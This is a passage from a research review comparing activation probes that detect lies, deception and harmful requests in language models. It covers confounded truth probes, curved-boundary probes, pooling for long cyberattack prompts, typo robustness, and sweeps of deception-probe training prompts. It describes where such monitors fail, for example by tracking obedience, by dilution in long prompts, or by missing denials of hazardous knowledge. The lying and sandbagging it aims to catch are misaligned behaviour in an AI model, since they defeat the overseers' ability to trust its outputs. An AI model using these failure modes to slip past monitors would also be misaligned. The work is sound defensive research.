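In three further tests, truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, earlier turns of the conversation reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely. In the second, the prompt describes a character who privately believes the false answer. In the third, only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for a new probe and six of the earlier ones, identified by their training data.

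| Training data | Each response after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | False answer more probable | Character believes it | False answer follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
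| Role-play with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All six earlier probes in the table ranked false answers above true ones when the false answers followed instructions. A large training set didn't prevent this. The probe trained on the largest dataset, with almost 130,000 responses, scored 0.032.

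The new probe is also linear, and most of its training data consists of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as always answering "No" when the right answer is "Yes". They included both the right and wrong answers and labelled them by factual correctness, so a probe that tracked obedience would get these examples wrong. Adding such questions about only cities and Spanish words raised the score with both responses after the character's prompt from 0.885 to 0.975, and the score on the instruction test from 0.105 to 1.000.

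The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data with those confounders in mind. The results on the 15 characters are better evidence that one direction can separate truth from falsehood across quite different role-plays. But the test covers only short factual answers, and on Gemma 3 27B the new probe scored just 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Other confounders probably exist too. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but 0.171 when both responses followed the character's prompt.

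Part of the disagreement over truth directions is about which statements count as lies. If a model playing a dishonest person says something false, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* labels the statement honest, whereas von Klinski and colleagues would label it a lie. A probe could match both sets of labels only by distinguishing two very similar kinds of role-play. Evidence about activations can't settle which label is right, because that depends on whether the monitor is meant to catch falsehoods or broken expectations.

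Confounded data can also make a concept look more unified than it is. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect lies about geography, science or history, with 12 facts per topic. AUROC was 1.0 for all six transfers between topics. But every lie followed the same role-play template, and every honest answer followed a short direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template, which would give the same perfect scores.

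### Subspaces, curved boundaries and kinds of lie

If a model doesn't represent lying as a single direction, a probe that can use more than one might detect lies better. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested this on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. A "two-direction" probe, based on work by Bürger and colleagues, first projects the activation onto one direction for truth and another for whether the statement is affirmative or negated. A quadratic probe adds products of pairs of activation entries, so the boundary between lies and honest statements can be curved.

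The table gives AUROC at two layers, first 20% and then 66% of the way through the model. The last column is for probes trained on other examples from the test dataset. These probes use activations from the model's response to a follow-up question about deception, so their scores show what is detectable there, not exactly what the other probes missed.

| Kind of lie | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Two directions | Quadratic | Trained on the test dataset |
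|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.44 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.66, 0.67 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.61 | 0.47, 0.38 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |

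Neither alternative consistently beat logistic regression. On a different model, Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe raised AUROC on denied knowledge from below chance (0.35) to about chance (0.54). Sparse autoencoder latents didn't help there either.

We can't tell from these results whether the model represents deception as one direction or several. A probe with a curved boundary can fit its training data in more ways, but it still can't learn what denials of hazardous knowledge look like if that data contains none. A better test would train both linear and curved probes on many kinds of lie and check whether the linear probe performs worse.

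Moustafa and colleagues interpret the very low scores on denied knowledge as a sign that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. The Llama results are a reason for caution, because the ranking changed from backwards to nearly correct between layers 20 and 40, and wording alone predicted most of the labels. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction of a probe's errors can also depend on the layer for negated statements.

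They also trained logistic regression separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and on all three together. The mixture was never the best choice for any test dataset, and at the earlier layer it had the lowest average. This seems to be only weak evidence against pooling, because all three kinds of lie came from the same source, so the mixture would have kept any shortcut they shared. The best single kind varied with the test dataset and layer, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

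### One probe or several

The evidence best fits a mixture of general and specific directions. Probes transfer between the five kinds of truth, and training on several kinds of lie helps them detect kinds left out of training, so at least some of the signal is general. But erasing this general signal leaves directions that work in only some domains, and sycophantic lies remain hard to detect without training on them. The weakness of this explanation is that it is hard to refute, since some arrangement of partly shared directions can fit almost any pattern of transfer.

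The case for entirely separate directions is weaker. It rests mostly on failed transfers, many of which have other explanations, such as the wrong layer, reversed labels, or training data in which honesty was correlated with obedience. None of these studies shows that two kinds of lie share no signal.

If there were one general direction, a developer would need only one probe and would do best to break the confounds in its training data. The forced wrong answers are one way to do this, and they worked with a few simple topics.

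If every kind of lie had its own direction, the developer would need a probe for each. Moustafa and colleagues suggest using separate probes and a component that selects one for each text. That component would have to identify the situation correctly before anyone knows whether the model is lying. Running every probe at once avoids this problem, but the probes' false alarms can add up, as with the union of guard models. Neither approach would include a probe for a kind of lie that nobody had foreseen.

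With a mixture, it makes sense to start with one broadly trained probe and add separate ones for the kinds of lie it misses. The developer can find these by leaving each kind out of training in turn. If the broad probe still catches the omitted kind, the signal is shared and a separate probe would add little. If it fails, the developer can put that kind back into the training data and compare the broad probe with a dedicated one at the same false-alarm rate. AUROC alone could hide a drop in detection from combining several kinds of lie in one probe. On Llama, the persona direction that averaged an AUROC of 0.899 across the benchmark caught only 47% of lies when its threshold flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers.

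## Which matters more, the training data or what the probe reads?

Most experiments so far changed one factor and kept the other fixed. Liu and colleagues raised accuracy by almost 15 points by training on more kinds of data. Replacing raw activations with sparse autoencoder latents mostly made little difference or made results worse. These findings don't settle which factor matters more, because the studies used different models, concepts and measures, and latents are only one of the things a probe can read.

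To compare the two factors fairly, researchers would train a probe on every combination of training set and features, test all the probes on the same new data, and avoid using the test labels to make any choices. They would also report how widely they varied each factor, because this can determine which one appears to matter more.

Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.85 plus an effect of the training set and an effect of the layer. One training set adds 0.10 and another subtracts 0.10, while one layer adds 0.05 and another subtracts 0.05. The variance is 0.01 across training sets and 0.0025 across layers, so the training set explains 80% of the total variation. Adding a third layer, so early in the model that it subtracts 0.25, raises the layer's share from 20% to 61%, even though the training sets and the original two layers are unchanged.

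No study in this section does all of this, but four come close enough to be useful.

### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that could detect cyberattack requests in very long prompts, but they trained most of their probes only on short ones. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did badly on long prompts. They tried adding long prompts to its training data and, separately, changing how it pools information across tokens. The new design computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

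The table gives error rates on long prompts and the overall test error. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, with the most weight on false alarms on everyday traffic.

| Probe | Training prompts | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain mean | Short | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | Short | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
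| Attention | Short and long | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Attention within windows | Short | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | Short | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |

Both remedies worked about equally well, but long-context training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the memory of the chips used to train the probe.

The plain attention probe fails on long prompts because the other tokens dilute the harmful part. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens and the probe gives each of them 400 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request gets 80% of the total weight in a 10,000-token prompt but only 4% in a 900,000-token prompt. Averaging over a ten-token window avoids this dilution because the result doesn't depend on the length of the rest of the prompt.

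Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score. If one window in ten million of harmless text exceeds the threshold, a 10,000-token prompt sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time. The probe in the last row of the table is an extreme case. It adds up the highest token scores from 20 scoring rules, and it caught every long attack but also flagged most of the harmless prompts.

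Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a good probe design and diverse training data, but their experiment supports the claim about design much better. The only change they made to the training data was to add long prompts, and better pooling made that extra data almost unnecessary for generalising to long prompts. They didn't remove the other kinds of training data one at a time, so we can't tell what the multi-turn conversations or the harmless security questions contributed.

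The error rates on other test sets don't fill this gap. The training data included 41 multi-turn attacks, yet the windowed probe missed 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks in the test. Among kinds of attack absent from the training data, it missed only 2.4% of known jailbreaks but 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten. So whether a kind of attack appeared in training didn't reliably predict how well the probe detected it. Diverse data may still be necessary, but these error rates don't show that it is.

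How much the new pooling seems to matter also depends on how the errors are weighted. In an earlier version of the overall measure, missed attacks counted a fifth as much as in the later one. By that earlier measure, the windowed probe and the plain attention probe scored almost the same (0.88% and 0.94%), even though the windowed probe missed 10% of the long attacks and the plain one missed 92%. On public datasets without a change in length, a plain attention probe did as well as the new designs or slightly better.

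Probe design mattered more than the random starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This lowered test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 points for the median design. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered test error from 6.4% to below 3%.

Choosing among random starts could help more with better validation data. For the plain attention probe, the start selected on the validation data had a test error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 starts on the test data had 1.8%. Part of that difference is luck, since the lowest of 100 noisy scores tends to understate the true error. But some starts probably did generalise better, and the validation data, which contained no long prompts, could not identify them.

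They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. The best one missed 4.8% of long attacks and had an overall error of 2.53%. They trained it only on short prompts, but the score that guided the search included some long ones. The windowed design had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because its designers already knew that length was the problem. Both designs change what the probe reads, but they were chosen using information about the new data.

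### Typing errors and where the probe reads

David and colleagues also tried both remedies on one problem. Their linear probe reads only the last token of the user's message. The typing slips described earlier, about three per message, lowered its detection rate by 12.0 percentage points at a 1% false alarm rate.

In three models, a typo rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average, but about ten tokens later the effect was less than 15% as large. A typo near the end of the message therefore disturbs the last token's activation much more than one near the beginning.

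To change the training data, the researchers added random combinations of slips to the training messages. The retrained probe still lost 3.7 points on the test messages. To change what the probe reads, they added about 30 tokens of neutral text after the user's message and trained a probe at the end of that text. The model processes the added text only for the probe, then answers from the original message. With this method, the probe lost only 0.6 points because of the slips, and detection on clean messages rose from 97.4% to 99.3%.

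Pooling over several tokens also worked, but the best pooling rule depended on where the slips occurred. The table shows the percentage points of detection lost at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Probe | About three slips, mostly near the end | A slip in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
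| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A mean over the whole message hardly changes if two or three tokens are wrong, but it can't ignore errors throughout the message. Attention and maximum pooling can rely on the tokens that still look normal. A more flexible classifier didn't help by itself. A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe.

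The comparison is nearly fair, since the model, layer and test messages stayed the same, but it covers several ways of reading the activations and only one way of changing the training data. The random combinations of slips in training also differed from the fixed combination in the test. This was deliberate, because a developer can't know which slips users will make, but training on the exact combination might have closed more of the gap. The study didn't test the two remedies together.

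The added text also helped on datasets the probe was not trained on. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, it raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5%, about the same as the best probes that read every token. On the seven datasets with both classes, detection at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 38.9% to 47.2%. But the added text no longer protected against typing slips, which caused a drop of 4.5 points on those seven datasets with the added text and 3.5 points without it.

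### Twenty-nine held-out datasets

David and colleagues conclude from their leave-one-dataset-out tests that results depend much more on which dataset they held out than on the probe type. Overall accuracy ranged only from 77.5% to 82.1% across five probe types, while accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 0% to 100%.

A calculation from their 145 published accuracies, one for each pairing of dataset and probe, supports this. The held-out dataset accounts for about 77% of the variance and the type of probe for less than 1%. Nearly all the rest comes from how particular probes do on particular datasets. On xLAM, a set of harmless requests to software tools, the attention probe was 99.5% accurate and the linear probe 7.3%. On InjecAgent, which has only malicious prompts, the linear probe caught all of them and the probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens caught 6.6%. The type of probe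 can therefore make a large difference on a given dataset, but these differences mostly cancel out when averaged across datasets. Some of the extreme results may also come from shifts in the probes' scores, since the threshold was fixed and most of the datasets have only one class.

The 77% does not measure the value of training data, because holding out a different dataset changes only one of 29 training sources but replaces all the test data. Most of the variation probably reflects how hard each dataset is. Checkervarty's half-gain sizes also varied mainly with the concept and the test dataset. Measuring the effect of training data requires keeping the test data fixed.

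### The prompts used to train lie detectors

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest sweep, of 2,000 deception probes trained with different combinations of four factors.

Each training example has a system prompt followed by a factual statement presented as the model's reply. The same statement appears once after an honest prompt, such as "Always tell the truth", and once after a dishonest one, such as "Always tell lies". The probe learns to tell from the activations on the reply whether the prompt was honest or dishonest. The researchers wrote 57 pairs of prompts with the help of a language model and used 12 sets of training examples built on different kinds of statement. They also varied the layer the probe reads (20, 25 or 31) and tried five options for which tokens of the reply it reads.

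They then tested the probes on deceptive and honest answers from other datasets and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each factor explained.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Set of statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues use "training data" to mean only the statements, so they conclude that the prompt matters far more than the training data. This report counts the prompts as training data too, because they are part of the training examples and determine which examples count as deceptive. Changing them doesn't change the layer, tokens or pooling, and they don't appear in the test conversations. Counted this way, training data explains 73% of the variance on Gemma, and feature choice explains 3%.

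The statements' share is small largely because the design pairs every statement with both labels, so its content can't help predict the label. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The result is consistent with that, but we would also expect it from a probe that had learned some other difference between the prompts. Similarly, the directions of Noël's probes for evaluation awareness depended heavily on the wording of the prompts and hardly at all on the tasks.

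As in the invented example, the comparison depends on how widely each factor varies. Seven of the 57 pairs are controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking or role-play. A probe trained on jokes should be a poor lie detector, so including such pairs would increase the variance due to prompts. The layers, by contrast, are all in the middle or later part of a 42-layer model. The layer made a large difference in the studies by Stacey and colleagues and by Poulis and colleagues. The sweep also didn't include latents or attention pooling.

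*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* didn't test diversity either, because each probe trained on a single pair of prompts. The 73% measures how much the choice of training data mattered, not how much a probe gains from training on several kinds. The natural next test would have been to train one probe on many pairs at once, but the paper doesn't report this.

### Matching the probe to the type of deception

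Natarajan and colleagues instead asked whether different types of deception need different probes. Sixteen of their prompt pairs each target one type, such as bluffing, concealment or giving a convenient answer under pressure. They compared these with a standard pair on ten datasets, using Gemma.

The standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a small validation sample from three of the datasets, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset of lies told under pressure about known facts, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. On a dataset where the model tries to convince a user of something false, the standard probe already scored 0.984, and the gain was 0.001.

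The 0.797 overestimates what a developer would get, because the researchers used the test labels to choose the probe. To see how much of the gain was luck, they split each dataset in half at random, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Much of the advantage is therefore real, but choosing a probe this way still requires labelled examples from the new source.

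They also tested the case where a developer knows the type of deception in advance. For each of the 16 types, they had a model produce honest and deceptive answers, then used the probe for that type. The matching probe beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 sets but was among the three best on only eight, so knowing the type helps but doesn't reliably identify the best probe. On several sets, nearly every targeted probe did well, so the probes must detect much of the same thing.

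The clearest evidence that training data was the limiting factor comes from probes trained on part of each test dataset. Their AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, while probes trained on the standard data averaged 0.689. The layer 20 activations could therefore separate the classes almost perfectly in those nine datasets. Some of the high scores may come from shortcuts within each dataset, so they are an upper limit on what better training data could achieve with these features.

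### Measuring activations against examples

In the three studies so far, changing the features meant choosing a different layer, token or pooling rule. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, change the coordinates. They choose a few hundred training examples as anchors and describe each new activation by its angle to every anchor. For an activation h and an anchor activation a, the angle is

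angle = arccos(h·a / (|h| |a|))

With 300 anchors, the probe reads 300 angles instead of several thousand activation entries. In the main version, h is one long vector made by joining the activations from all layers. The method is meant to move a probe from one language model to another, but the researchers also tested transfer between datasets within the same model. That test directly compares changing the features with changing the training data.

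The task is to predict which of two answers to a question is correct, using the activation just before the model answers. The questions come from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), SciQ (science) and a general-knowledge section of MMLU (a large collection of exam-style questions). The table gives AUROC averaged over six models. The standard probe reads the raw activation at one layer, 80% of the way through the model.

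| Test dataset | Training dataset | Standard probe | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | TruthfulQA | 0.699 | 0.816 |
| MMLU | SciQ | 0.952 | 0.963 |
| SciQ | TruthfulQA | 0.749 | 0.880 |
| SciQ | MMLU | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA | SciQ | 0.732 | 0.740 |
| TruthfulQA | MMLU | 0.730 | 0.754 |

On MMLU, switching to anchors raised the TruthfulQA probe's AUROC by 0.117. Keeping the standard probe but training it on SciQ instead of TruthfulQA raised AUROC by 0.253. Doing both raised it by 0.264, so anchoring added only 0.011 once the probe was trained on SciQ. The same pattern holds when SciQ is the test dataset. The training sets are similar in size, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

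On TruthfulQA, neither change helped much. Training on SciQ and training on MMLU gave almost the same AUROC, and adding anchors raised it by between 0.008 and 0.024. A standard probe trained on TruthfulQA itself reached 0.894. The probes lacked training data that resembled TruthfulQA, perhaps because SciQ and MMLU contain few questions on which a popular answer is wrong.

Most of the gain from anchoring came from the change of coordinates, not from reading more layers. An anchored probe trained on TruthfulQA and limited to the standard probe's depth scored 0.794 on MMLU, close to the 0.816 with all layers. Having fewer inputs may also contribute to the gain, as it may have when Yoo and Skapars restricted a probe to a few directions.

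Anchoring also helped with mathematics. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, to predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer would be correct. Anchors raised AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753 on GSM8K, which has easier word problems. The gain was smaller on new MATH problems, from 0.779 to 0.818.

On safety data, anchoring did not improve the probes on average. The probes predicted whether a separate safety model would classify a reply as unsafe. When trained on replies to BeaverTails prompts and tested on replies to real users' messages from Toxic-chat, their AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.702 with anchors. In the other direction, it rose from 0.839 to 0.855.

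Of the four studies, this one comes closest to a fair comparison because it tests both training sets with both kinds of features on the same data. But each probe was trained on a single dataset, so the gains again come from replacing the training data rather than diversifying it.

### When each remedy works

The table compares these results with those of earlier probe studies. A dash means the study has no comparable result for that factor. Figures are AUROC unless marked otherwise.

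| Study and test | Starting point | Different training data | Different features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues: long attacks missed | 87.9% | 1.3% (long prompts added) | 3.0% (windowed pooling) |
| David and colleagues: detection lost to typing slips | 12.0 points | 3.7 points (slips added) | 0.6 points (reading later) |
| Natarajan and colleagues: share of variance, Gemma | – | 73% (prompts and statements) | 3% (layer and tokens) |
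| Bakker and Louizos: MMLU, trained on TruthfulQA | 0.699 | 0.952 (SciQ instead) | 0.816 (anchors) |
| Liu and colleagues: accuracy on eight datasets | 54.4% | 69.2% (41 datasets) | At least 3 points in a separate test (attention heads) |
| Stacey and colleagues: prediction-rejection ratio, different task | – | +0.02 (four times as many examples) | +0.49 (middle layer, not final) |
| Heindrich and colleagues: other answerability datasets | – | Sometimes much worse (BoolQ instead of SQuAD) | Mixed (single latents) |
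| Smith and colleagues: new jailbreaks | 0.999 | – | Lower (latents) |
| Kantamneni and colleagues: eight shifted tasks | – | – | Lower overall (latents) |
| Fomin: held-out datasets, Llama | 0.912 | – | 0.838 (latents) |
| Yoo and Skapars: sandbagging | 0.606 | – | 0.832 (components chosen with test labels) |
| von Klinski and colleagues: false answer follows instructions | 0.105 | 1.000 (forced wrong answers added) | – |
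| Al Zami and colleagues: held-out kinds of lie, Llama | 0.732 | 0.850 (five datasets, not one) | – |
| Checkervarty: instruction following, 590 examples | 0.71 | 0.84 (prompt describing the test kinds) | – |

The rows suggest when each remedy is likely to work. Averaging the columns would be meaningless, because the measures differ and many entries are the best of several attempts.

Changing the features works best when the probe has already learned the right signal but the new text dilutes or disturbs it. Extra length and typos change which tokens clearly show that a request is harmful, but not what makes it harmful, so reading the activations in a different place or combining them differently is enough. This needs no labelled examples of the new text, but it does require knowing how the text will differ. Windowed pooling would not help a probe that had never learned to recognise a certain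 kind of lie.

Changing the training data works best when the labels fit more than one concept. If the truthful answer is always the obedient one, a probe for obedience and a probe for truth will make the same predictions on the training set. Reading a different layer might happen to produce a probe for truth, but you couldn't tell from the training data whether it had. Von Klinski and colleagues' training data includes forced wrong answers, which separate the two concepts directly.

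Training a fresh probe on labelled data from the new source, as described earlier, tests whether the current features are good enough. Even if they are, another fix may cost less than better training data. The plain attention probe passed this test on long prompts, but windowed pooling achieved nearly the same result without the 22-fold increase in training cost.

The order of the two changes also matters. Anchors seemed to add 0.117 on MMLU with TruthfulQA as training data, but they added only 0.011 with SciQ. For anyone who plans to broaden the training data, it therefore makes sense to do so before comparing features, since a feature that makes up for narrow data may add little once the data has improved.
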